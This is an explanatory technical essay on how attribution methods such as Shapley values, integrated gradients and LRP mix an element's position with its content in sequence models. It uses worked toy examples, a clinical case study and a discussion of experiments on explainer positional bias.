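# Position and Content in Attribution for Sequence Models: How They Are Confused and How to Separate Them

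## Attribution scores and how sequence models represent order

Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. In a sequence model, which reads its input in order, the parts are the elements of the sequence, such as the words of a sentence, the entries in a patient's record, or the readings from a sensor. The method that computes the scores is called the explainer. An element can influence a prediction through what it is (its content) or where it is in the sequence (its position), and most explainers return a single score that combines the two.

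*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a hospital example. Hill and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict from the first twelve hours of an intensive-care record whether a patient would stay three days or more. For one patient the model predicted a shorter stay, and a standard explainer gave a high score to a bedside glucose test in the last quarter of the record. A doctor can't tell from that score alone whether the test itself mattered or its lateness did. When Hill and colleagues scored the two separately, they found that the test's importance was mainly positional. A late glucose test pointed to a longer stay, while the test itself is routine and reveals little about the patient. Shuffling the same entries often changed the prediction to a stay of three days or more, so the model was clearly sensitive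 to order.

This example is limited, however, because Hill and colleagues stripped the numerical part from the codes in their records. The entry therefore seems to record that staff carried out a glucose test but not what they measured, so "content" here means only the presence of a test. Without the measured values, we can't use this example to determine whether an alarming result would have outweighed its late position, although Hill and colleagues motivate their method with a similar question about an elevated lab value.

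Any attribution is a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, liken it to how people assign blame by imagining the outcome without the supposed cause. The baseline is the input that represents this absence. It might be a black picture for an image, and it is usually a special mask token or a vector of zeros for a sequence. Attribution methods differ in how they get from the baseline to the real input.

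### Masking and Shapley values

The most direct method is to mask one element by replacing it with an uninformative value, without changing its position in the sequence, then rerun the model and measure the change in output. Masking each element alone is not enough, because elements can carry overlapping information. If two tests carry the same information, masking either one barely changes the output, so both score near zero even when together they determined the prediction.

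The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with overlap by averaging. It is an element's average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other elements. Write $N$ for the set of $n$ elements and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the elements in $S$ are present and the rest carry the mask. Element $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

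Suppose a sentiment model gives the phrase "not good" a score of −1. With "not" masked the score is +2, with "good" masked it is −0.5, and with both words masked it is 0. Adding "good" therefore raises the score by 2 when "not" is masked and lowers it by 0.5 when "not" is present. The average of these two changes, 0.75, is the Shapley value of "good". The same calculation gives −1.75 for "not", and the two values sum to the phrase's score of −1.

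Textbooks often describe the Shapley value as an average over all the orders in which elements could join. These are the orders in which elements are unmasked, but they are easy to confuse with the order of the sequence itself. In the example there are two, since either "good" or "not" can be unmasked first. In every run, "not" occupies the first slot and "good" the second, so the model never receives the phrase "good not". A Shapley value can therefore average over every joining order and still contain no information about what would happen if the words were rearranged.

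The exact sum can't be computed for most real inputs because the number of subsets doubles with each element, which *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) gives as the reason for sampling. Hill and colleagues capped their hospital records at 150 tokens, and a record of that length has about 10<sup>45</sup> subsets. KernelSHAP, the explainer behind the glucose score, avoids the exact sum by using a result from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). The paper proves that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which elements are present, provided each subset has the right weight. Nearly empty and nearly full subsets get the most weight. With four elements, for example, a subset of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two has a weight of 1/8. An analyst can therefore sample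 a manageable number of subsets, run the model on each and fit the regression.

Lundberg and Lee define the model's output with an element missing as its expected output given the remaining elements. For text or medical codes, the usual shortcut is to replace the missing element with a mask token, as Hill and colleagues did for KernelSHAP. Either way, the remaining elements keep their positions, so the method varies content while holding order fixed. It also gives the model sequences with many elements missing. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations of input and baseline could produce artefacts, because the network may not have been trained on anything like them.

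### Integrated gradients

A neural network is differentiable almost everywhere, so an analyst can also measure how steeply the output changes as an input changes. Using this gradient directly as an attribution score can mislead, because the gradient is zero wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the function's only variable would get a score of zero.

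Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the model and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled from $x'$ to $x$. The scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model.

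Completeness does not determine the individual scores. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers outputs 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) and 1 at an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, because the first number is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either number alone from the baseline leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

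The choice of baseline also affects the scores, so two analysts can run integrated gradients on the same model and the same record and get different results. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each word's embedding (the list of numbers by which a network represents a word) with a zero vector, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They acknowledge that a row of zeros is not a valid text. Hill and colleagues used the embedding of the mask token instead. With either baseline, each element keeps its position while its content changes gradually from the baseline to the actual input. Whether the information about position also changes depends on where in the model the analyst applies the method. Sundararajan and colleagues had no need to discuss this because their text models were a convolutional and a recurrent network, not transformers.

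### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, never alters the input. It runs the model once, takes the output score as the total relevance, and hands that total back through the network layer by layer until it arrives at the input. At each layer a unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}+\epsilon}\,R_j ,$$

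where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$ above, and $\epsilon$ a small constant. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

When $\epsilon$ is zero, this rule conserves relevance, so the total is the same at every layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states the principle as the contributions in each layer summing to the model's raw score for its prediction. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains that the $\epsilon$ term is there to prevent the instability that arises when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule without $\epsilon$ turns a relevance of 2 into 60 and −58. An $\epsilon$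 of 0.1 halves both figures, but they then total 1, so half the relevance is lost. Practitioners accept some loss of this kind. AttnLRP, a 2024 version with special rules for transformers, relaxes strict conservation, but *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) still uses it because its attributions reflect the model's computation better than those of the alternatives.

LRP holds the entire forward run fixed, including every activation and the order of the input. Lundberg and Lee point out that the original method, though it appears to have no baseline, is equivalent to a comparison with a network whose activations are all zero. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection: they constructed two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps, and LRP gave the inputs different scores. That is a defect when the goal is to find out what a model's output depends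 on. It is less of a problem when the goal is to find out how a particular network arrived at its output, as it often is in studies of how a network handles order.

### How order reaches a transformer

The core operation of a transformer is attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each element. It compares the query of element $i$ with the key of element $j$ through the product $q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, converts these scores into weights, and gives element $i$ a weighted mixture of the values. Attention weights describe only one step of the computation, which limits their use as attribution scores. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the weights did not always agree with gradient-based importance or with the model's behaviour.

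Nothing in that product depends on position, so shuffling the elements doesn't change the mixture each one receives. Models that generate text are a partial exception, because they prevent each element from attending to later ones, which provides some information about order. Designers therefore supply the order separately, through a positional encoding.

The oldest approach adds a vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. If $E_i$ is the embedding of the token in place $i$ and $P_i$ the vector for that place, the network receives $z_i=E_i+P_i$. In a learned encoding the vectors $P_i$ are parameters that training adjusts like any others, one for each place up to a maximum length. A sinusoidal encoding, which the original transformer used, computes them from a formula:

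$$P_i[2d]=\sin\!\big(i/10000^{2d/D}\big),\qquad P_i[2d+1]=\cos\!\big(i/10000^{2d/D}\big),$$

where $D$ is the length of the embedding and $d$ now counts pairs of coordinates within it. The first pair completes a cycle about every six places, and the last takes tens of thousands, rather as the hands of a clock turn at different speeds and jointly fix the hour.

Rotary encoding leaves the embedding alone. In each layer it rotates the queries and keys, pair of coordinates by pair of coordinates, through an angle proportional to their place. If $R_m$ is the rotation for place $m$, the comparison between a query at place $m$ and a key at place $n$ becomes

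$$(R_m q)^\top(R_n k)=q^\top R_{n-m}\,k .$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance $n-m$, so moving both elements ten places to the right does not change the comparison. Bakish and colleagues list LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma among the model families that use rotary encoding.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), from Press, Smith and Lewis, is simpler still. It subtracts a penalty for distance from each attention score:

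$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d}-m\,(i-j),\qquad j\le i,$$

with a fixed slope $m$ for each attention head, one of several copies of the attention operation that run side by side. At a slope of 1/2, an element ten places back loses 5 points, which cuts its weight relative to the current element to less than a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. At a slope of 1/256 the same element keeps 96 per cent. Some heads are thus nearly blind beyond their immediate neighbourhood, whatever the distant elements contain.

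What an attribution method can score depends on which of these designs the model uses. With learned or sinusoidal encodings, the word embedding and positional vector are added together before the first layer. An integrated gradients baseline that sets this sum to zero removes position along with the word, while one that zeroes only the word embedding keeps position constant. Rotary encoding and ALiBi apply position inside the attention layers, so there is no positional vector at the input to score. Bakish and colleagues found that earlier forms of LRP for transformers passed no relevance to positional encodings of any type, and they wrote rules that do.

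A state-space model such as Mamba has no positional vector, rotation or distance penalty for an explainer to isolate. It reads the sequence one element at a time and carries the past in a hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each step. This recurrence is how the model represents order. An early element passes through more updates than a recent one before the model makes its prediction, so swapping two elements generally changes the final state. Masking an element does not remove its step from the recurrence, because the model also updates the hidden state when it reads the mask token.

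### Position and timing

In all these schemes, position is an element's place in the sequence, such as first, second or hundredth. Timing is the element's clock time, or the time elapsed since another event. People use "late" for both, but in clinical records an element can be late in one sense and not the other.

| Place in the order | Entry | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admission | 08:00 | 08:00 |
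| 2 | Glucose test | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| 3 | Insulin | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| 4 | Glucose test | 11:00 | 19:00 |

The second glucose test is fourth in both records. For patient A it comes an hour after the insulin and may well be a check on the drug, while for patient B it comes nine hours after and looks more like a routine evening reading. A transformer that receives only the entries and their places gets identical inputs for the two patients and must return identical predictions. Timing has no effect on the model, so no explainer could find one. An entry's place can also change when its time does not. If a nurse adds a blood-pressure reading to patient A's record at 08:30, the second glucose test moves from fourth to fifth place, but its clock time is still 11:00.

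So the glucose test from the intensive-care record was late in that it fell in the last quarter of the entries. It may not have fallen in the last three of the twelve hours, since staff may record dozens of entries in one hour and hardly any in the next. For records with irregular intervals, Hill and colleagues offer an extension that replaces the running count with one time index per visit, such as 1, 3 and 9, and treats all entries within a visit as interchangeable. This makes the explainer's scale of lateness more sensible, but if the model's input left out the gaps between entries, the model still has no information about them.

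## How a single score mixes position with content

The bedside glucose test got its high score largely because it came late in the record. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how an element's place gets into a score that carries only the element's name. Let each element contribute the product of two numbers,

$$f(v,w)=v\,w,$$

where $v$ depends only on what the element is and $w$ only on where it is, and let the model's output be the sum of these products. Attention works loosely like this, since it multiplies an element's value vector by a weight that may depend on distance. In a real transformer the weight also depends on content, so the two factors are never this cleanly separate.

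Element A has $v=8$ and $w=0.125$, and element B has $v=1$ and $w=1$. Masking an element sets its $v$ to 0 and leaves its $w$ unchanged, so masking either one lowers the output by 1. The two elements therefore get the same score, even though A has stronger content and a weaker position than B.

To split the score, treat content and position as the two players in a Shapley calculation. Each needs a reference value. For content this is 0, as before. For position, take 0.5, which might be the average weight over all the places in the sequence. Element A then has four possible outputs:

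| | Reference place, $w=0.5$ | Actual place, $w=0.125$ |
|---|---|---|
| Content absent, $v=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Content present, $v=8$ | 4 | 1 |

For A, adding content first raises the output from 0 to 4, and moving A to its actual place then lowers the output to 1. Adding position first changes nothing, because an absent element contributes 0 wherever it is, and content then adds 1. Content therefore gets the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5, and position gets the average of −3 and 0, which is −1.5. For B, content adds 0.5 at the reference place and 1 at the actual place, so it gets 0.75. Position adds 0.5 if it is added second and nothing if it is added first, so it gets 0.25. Each pair sums to the original score of 1, but the separate scores show that A's place lowers the output while B's place raises it.

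### Why the split has no unique answer

With a reference weight of $w_0$, the same steps give content $v(w+w_0)/2$ and position $v(w-w_0)/2$. The result depends heavily on $w_0$:

| Reference $w_0$ | A: content | A: position | B: content | B: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 1 | 0 |

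With a reference of 0, the calculation does not distinguish A from B. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) works through this case, in which the Shapley value gives each factor of a product half the credit. With a reference of 1, all of B's score belongs to its content, because B is already at the reference position.

The ambiguity comes from the interaction between the two factors. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that fourteen attribution methods all add up the effects of variables acting alone and the effects of variables acting together. The methods differ mainly in how they divide these effects among the variables. At a reference of 0.5, A's content alone contributes 4, its position alone contributes 0, and their interaction contributes −3. The Shapley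 value assigns half of the −3 to each factor. Occlusion-1, which resets one variable at a time and records the change in output, assigns the full −3 to each. It therefore gives content 1 and position −3, which sum to −2, although the actual output is 1.

Deng and colleagues propose that the variables taking part in an interaction should share all of it and that no other variable should receive any. This rules out Occlusion-1 but doesn't determine how to divide the interaction between position and content. The whole −3 could go to either one. The Shapley value's symmetry axiom requires equal shares, but an analyst may reasonably doubt that content and position are symmetrical, since a word can exist without a particular place but a place in a sequence always has something in it.

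An analyst can also report the interaction separately instead of dividing it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes SHAP interaction values, which do this for pairwise interactions. In the example, A gets a content effect of 4 and an interaction of −3, and B gets 0.5 for both. The content effects are in the ratio 8 to 1, the true ratio of the two values of $v$, at any reference above 0. The equal split does not give this ratio at any reference in the table. Separate reporting adds a number for each element, and the sizes of the effects still depend on the reference.

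Geneticists had a similar argument about heritability, which divides the variation in a trait between genes and environment. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Richard Lewontin's objection that the division depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population sampled, so the same genes in a different mix of environments would give a different figure. Likewise, an average place computed over all possible orders differs from one computed over the orders in a hospital's records, so an analyst who reports a position score needs to state which average it uses.

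### Three different errors

Attribution methods can mix position with content in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy. People often describe all of them as a single defect.

A score read as a measure of content can also reflect position. A reader makes this mistake with A and B by taking their equal scores to mean that their contents matter equally. The glucose test resembles B, while potassium chloride, a drug in the same patient's record, looks more like A. Hill and colleagues note that potassium chloride usually treats a fairly minor deficiency, so its presence supported the model's prediction of a short stay, but less so the later it came. KernelSHAP gave it a relatively low score, which they attribute to its position. The evidence is one record, and the content and position scores come from their own method, so the example illustrates the error without showing how common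 it is.

Scores can also leave out the effect of position entirely. Hill and colleagues give a toy game in which a player draws three hats, a bag and then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if the player already has the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves count only in matching pairs. The sequence is worth 0, and removing items from it never changes that, because the hats come before the bag and the gloves don't match. Every item's ordinary Shapley value is therefore 0. If the bag came first, the sequence would be worth 9, and the bag would score 4.5 and each hat 1.5. The zeros are correct for the sequence as drawn, but they don't show that it is worth nothing because of its order.

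The same omission occurs when position contributes a term of its own. Suppose the model adds a number $p$ for each place, regardless of what the place contains, so that an element contributes $vw+p$. Masking removes $vw$ but leaves $p$. The scores still sum to the difference between the real output and the baseline output, as they should, but $p$ is in both outputs and cancels, so no element gets credit for it.

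Finally, the explainer can give some positions higher scores regardless of how the model uses position. If it adds 0.3 to the score of the last element, B gets 1.3 and A gets 1, although masking either one lowers the output by exactly 1. The last element would seem to matter more even if the model's output didn't depend on order. Splitting the score into content and position doesn't remove this error, because the explainer's bias ends up in the position score and looks like a property of the model. Measuring this bias requires a model whose use of position the analyst already knows.

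### Masking, deletion and the baseline

How an analyst removes an element affects its score. *Shapley Sets* (2023) notes that the removal method determines which interactions the Shapley value divides among elements. In a sequence, the method also determines whether the other elements change position.

Suppose A is first and B last in a sequence of four, with two elements of $v=2$ between them. The weights of the four places are 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 1, which average 0.5. The output is 1 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.75. Masking A lowers it by 1, to 2.75. Deleting A moves the other three elements one place towards the front, where their weights are lower, and the output falls to 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.375. This is a fall of 2.375, of which 1 is A's own contribution and 1.375 comes from moving the other elements. An element with no content in first place would therefore get a deletion score of 1.375.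 B is last, so deleting it moves nothing and its score stays at 1.

Masking therefore measures what an element's content adds at its position, while deletion measures how the prediction would change if the element had never been in the sequence. Deletion is sometimes the right comparison. If a nurse had not ordered a test, the record would have no blank in its place, and later entries would be one place earlier. But the score then partly reflects the change in the other entries' positions. Which positions or distances change depends on the model. In a model with rotary encoding, deleting an element from the middle of a sequence leaves the distances within each half unchanged but brings the two halves one place closer together.

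An analyst can also remove an element without renumbering the rest, so that the positions run 1, 3, 4. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did this by blocking attention to the removed token. They compared five ways of removing random tokens from the inputs of two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and used the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered inputs were. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention or inserted a mask token. On a sentiment task, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, and BERT's was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with the mask token. The differences nearly disappeared when they trained a classifier on inputs with missing tokens. Deletion therefore changes the positions of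 later tokens and also gives an ordinary model a kind of input it has rarely seen. Training can make such inputs more familiar, but deletion still changes the later tokens' positions.

A similar option exists for image models. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compares filling patches of a picture with a colour to dropping them from a vision transformer, in which each patch already carries the encoding of its own location. For a convolutional network, explanations made with eight different filler colours agreed with one another hardly more than random explanations did. Dropping patches avoids that inconsistency because there is no filler to choose. *LibraGrad* (2024) uses the same procedure and gives the further reason that a model may still use a blacked-out patch as scratch space for its own computation.

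Masking depends on the model treating the mask as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Models that only predict the next token have no such trained baseline, and zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs to them. A fixed-order score from one of these models may therefore include the effect of the filler itself.

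Masking does not always keep positions fixed either. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines a test on DNA models that replaces letters with N, the symbol for an unknown base. DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, and an N breaks up these groups. A window of 512 letters took 111.5 tokens on average before masking, 142.3 with 20 letters masked and 445.9 with 300 masked. Masking a letter in DNABERT-2 therefore also shifts the tokens after it. HyenaDNA, which reads one letter at a time, stayed at 513 tokens throughout. The test is called deletion even though it replaces letters, so a procedure's name is not a reliable guide to how it affects position.

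The choice of baseline raises the same issue in integrated gradients. In the earlier model, an element contributes $vw+p$, and in this example B has a $p$ of 0.5. A baseline that removes the word but keeps the positional encoding gives B a score of 1, which is what its content adds at that position. A baseline that removes both gives B a score of 1.5, which is what the word and its position add together. Both scores are correct, but the second comes from a comparison with an input that has no positions, which no real sequence can match. With learned or sinusoidal encodings, the explainer returns only the total of 1.5, so its output doesn't show that 0.5 comes from position.

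### In what sense this is confounding

The score combines the influences of position and content in one number. The literature sometimes calls this confounding, which in statistics usually means that a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect. A and B involve no such factor, because their scores come from a single input to a known function, with no data in which anything could be correlated. More data wouldn't separate the two influences, even if every element appeared in every position equally often, because the score has no separate term for position.

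In real data, content is also correlated with position. Admission comes first in a hospital record, discharge drugs tend to come near the end, and a film review often closes with a verdict. A model trained on hospital records may learn to predict recovery from a discharge drug or from whatever comes last, and on ordinary records the two rules give nearly the same predictions. An analyst can tell them apart by shuffling the events within each record. However, Hase and colleagues argue that a model's output on inputs unlike its training data depends partly on accidents such as the random seed. Shuffling then shows how this particular network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which may differ from how it would behave if discharge drugs had often come early in its training data.

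### Rankings, hidden reliance and averages

A and B tie when ranked by score, and a small change in either score would put one ahead. This matters when someone uses the ranking to make a choice that depends on content, such as which laboratory tests to keep in a smaller model. Dropping A because of its modest score would discard an element that contributes 8 whenever it appears last in the sequence.

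A single score can also hide a model's reliance on position. Suppose a model attends almost entirely to the last entry in a patient's record. Each explanation gives that entry a high score but labels it by its content, such as a glucose test for one patient and a chest X-ray for another. A doctor who reads the explanations one at a time sees plausible clinical reasons. The problem would become apparent only if the hospital's software began listing entries in a different order and predictions changed for patients whose condition hadn't.

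Averaging scores over many samples can make position effects worse. Take two drugs with the same content value, $v=2$. One is in the last place ($w=1$) in 90 per cent of records and in the first place ($w=0.125$) in the rest, and the other has these proportions reversed. Their average scores are 1.825 and 0.425, so one drug appears more than four times as important as the other although their contents are equal. Collecting more records from the same hospital makes the estimate of this ratio more precise but does not correct it. If scores are signed, an element that raises the prediction early in the record and lowers it late can also average close to zero and look irrelevant.

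Some researchers average attribution scores by position instead of by content. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) computes a gradient-based score for each position in a language model's input, scales the scores to sum to 1, and aggregates them to isolate the model's positional bias. This suits the task better than averaging by word, but it removes the effect of content only if each position contains a similar mix of words. The average also includes any bias the attribution method has toward certain positions.

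### When a single score is enough

A defender of ordinary attribution can answer that the scores of A and B are still correct. Masking either entry in its original position lowers the output by 1, so 1 is the right answer for a doctor who wants to know how much that entry contributes to this prediction in this record. Computing this score requires no reference weight and no imaginary record in which a patient receives treatment before arriving at the hospital.

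The split is also easy to misinterpret. Moving A from a place of weight 0.5 to its actual place changes its contribution by −3, but its position score is only −1.5, because the calculation assigns half of the interaction to content. Using the position score to predict the effect of moving A would therefore give half the true value. The single score, by contrast, corresponds to a change that an analyst can make and observe.

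This reply seems right, though limited. It implies that when a score includes the effect of position, the mistake lies in how people read the score rather than in how it was calculated. Hase and colleagues call explanations "socially misaligned" when they convey one kind of information and people expect another. They were discussing unfamiliar inputs, but the term also fits a fixed-order score that a reader takes as a measure of the element itself. The reply doesn't justify using an explainer that favours certain positions, because that explainer's scores are wrong even for the given order.

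A single score is enough in some settings. If each place in the input always holds the same variable, such as age first and blood pressure second, position never varies independently of content, so there is nothing useful to separate. If order is part of the meaning, as in much of language, moving a word produces a different sentence, and scoring the word apart from its place may make little sense. A single score is also enough when the model barely responds to order. When Hill and colleagues moved sentences around in film reviews, their sentiment classifier's output changed fairly little, so a sentence's fixed-order score is close to a content score in that case.

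An analyst can check for this with little compute by shuffling the elements within each of a sample of inputs, rerunning the model, and examining the change for each input separately, since increases and decreases can cancel in an average. If the outputs change, a fixed-order score still describes each element in its own position, but it can't be used to compare elements in different positions or make predictions about records in a different order.

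## Telling the model's use of position from the explainer's preference for it

To tell whether high scores at the end of a sequence come from the network or the explainer, an analyst needs data in which position carries no information and a network that uses evidence wherever it appears.

Suppose 1,000 test sentences have 20 words each, and every sentence contains exactly one word that determines its class, either "superb" or "dreadful", among neutral filler. The deciding word appears in each of the 20 positions in exactly 50 sentences. If the network classifies all 1,000 correctly, it must be using that word at every position, because nothing else distinguishes the classes. A faithful explainer should then rank the word first in every sentence, so its top choices should fall 50 times in each position. If 200 of them fall in the last position, at least 150 are wrong, and the error comes from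 the explainer. This conclusion doesn't hold if the network is right only when the word comes late, because the skew may then accurately reflect what the network uses. The analyst therefore has to check accuracy at each position as well as balance the data.

### Six explainers on sequences with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, removed the signal instead of spreading it evenly. They built three artificial datasets of 20-token sequences. One mixes "table", "the" and full stops at random, another contains only full stops and commas, and the last shuffles a fixed set of different punctuation marks. The labels are random, so there is nothing to learn. They fine-tuned two text classifiers, BERT (which has a learned positional encoding) and ModernBERT (a 2024 successor with rotary encoding), on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, and repeated the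 training with ten random seeds. The classifiers stayed around chance, with F1 scores (which balance false alarms against misses) between 0.33 and 0.55.

They then ran six explainers on 1,000 test sequences and kept only the top-ranked token from each explanation. Two of the explainers, Partition SHAP and LIME, alter the input and measure how the output changes. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values for groups of tokens, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for the altered inputs. The other four are the plain gradient ("vanilla gradient"), integrated gradients, and versions of both multiplied by the input.

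For each explainer, the top choices form a distribution $P$ over the 20 places. Kamp and colleagues compare distributions by the Jensen-Shannon distance, whose usual definition is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their main measure, Bias-agg, pools the choices from all ten runs and takes the distance from a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every place a share of 1/20:

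$$\text{Bias-agg}=\mathrm{JS}(P,U).$$

Bias-attr is an explainer's average distance from the other five explainers on the same type of model. Bias-cons is the average distance between runs with different seeds, for one explainer and one type of model. The same three measures give the lexical bias when applied to which token ranks highest instead of its position.

The distances are easier to read with some reference points. An explainer that chose the first token in half of the sequences and spread its other choices evenly would have a Bias-agg of 0.45, and one that chose it in three quarters would have 0.65. Chance variation over 10,000 choices would produce only about 0.02. The position results for five of the explainers, with the average for all six, were:

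| Explainer | "table", "the", full stop: BERT | ModernBERT | Full stops and commas: BERT | ModernBERT | Different marks: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
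| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Average of six | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The vanilla gradient had the largest distance from uniform in five of the six columns. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it mostly selected the first token, while on BERT it tended to skew towards the end of the sequence. Integrated gradients did much better on position but showed some preference for full stops over commas.

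For lexical bias, the order of the two models was reversed. BERT averaged 0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 on the three datasets, and ModernBERT averaged about 0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, in which a model with more of one bias has less of the other. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially since they also differ in size, pre-training and positional encoding, and their position averages tie on full stops and commas. The trade-off also doesn't hold for individual explainers. On BERT with different punctuation marks, the vanilla gradient has the largest position and lexical biases of the six explainers. Elsewhere Kamp and colleagues describe the two biases as apparently unrelated, which fits these figures better.

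### Whose preference is it?

Kamp and colleagues conclude that, because they controlled for position and vocabulary, the bias should come from the explainer and not from the model, but their design doesn't establish this. When labels are random, position doesn't help a network predict them, but the network's output can still depend on position. A classifier at chance still computes an output from its tokens, and its pre-training, positional encoding and random initial weights may all make that output more sensitive to the first token than to the tenth. An explainer that reported this sensitivity correctly would have a high Bias-agg. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the measure conflates the two sources.

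Their other results suggest that the networks contribute a good deal to the skew. A new seed changes the network but not the explainer's formula, though it can also change the random sampling that some explainers use. If the formula alone caused the skew, every run would show roughly the same one. But the average position distance between runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, while chance variation between two sets of 1,000 choices would give about 0.08. The vanilla gradient also ranges from 0.05 to 0.66 on ModernBERT, depending on the dataset, which is hard to explain by a fixed bias toward the first position.

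The formula for a gradient does not refer to position. In a network that ignored word order, moving a word would therefore move its gradient with it, and across shuffled inputs the top-ranked token would be equally likely to appear at any position. The same is true of integrated gradients with an identical baseline at every position, and of exact Shapley values. So when the vanilla gradient repeatedly ranks the first token highest, the network's gradient is larger there. If the explainer is at fault, the fault is in using local steepness to measure contribution. By contrast, an explainer that groups neighbouring tokens before scoring them could add a positional preference that does not come from the network.

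Bias-attr comes closer to isolating the explainer's effect, because all six explainers ran on the same networks. If they differ on which positions matter, the network can't be the only cause. But the measure doesn't identify which explainer is wrong, and two explainers can give different results because they measure different things, as a gradient and a masking test do. Kamp and colleagues found that the explainer furthest from the others was also furthest from uniform in six of six cases for position and four of six for vocabulary, which they take as a sign that unusual explanations are more likely to be biased. Part of this overlap is geometric, because when most explainers are fairly close to uniform, one that is far from uniform must also be far from the others.

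### Three sentences in all six orders

In their second experiment, Kamp and colleagues gave the same two models a real signal to learn. They trained them to detect causal statements ("because", "as a result of") using sentences from annotated texts on subjects such as climate change and traffic congestion. Each input joins three sentences that are either all causal or all non-causal. Every set of three appears in all six orders, in both training and testing, which gives 5,400 training inputs and 600 test inputs. The sentence with the strongest causal wording is therefore first in two orders, second in two and last in two. If explanations pick that sentence wherever it appears, their top choices divide equally among the three positions, which is the uniform baseline.

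Both models reached F1 scores above 0.98, and the biases were much smaller than on the artificial data. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, more so for non-causal inputs. ModernBERT's explanations were nearly even on non-causal inputs, with biases of 0.01 to 0.03. On causal inputs, the biases ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. A bias of 0.11 would result if about 45 per cent of the top choices fell in one of the three positions and the rest were split evenly between the other two.

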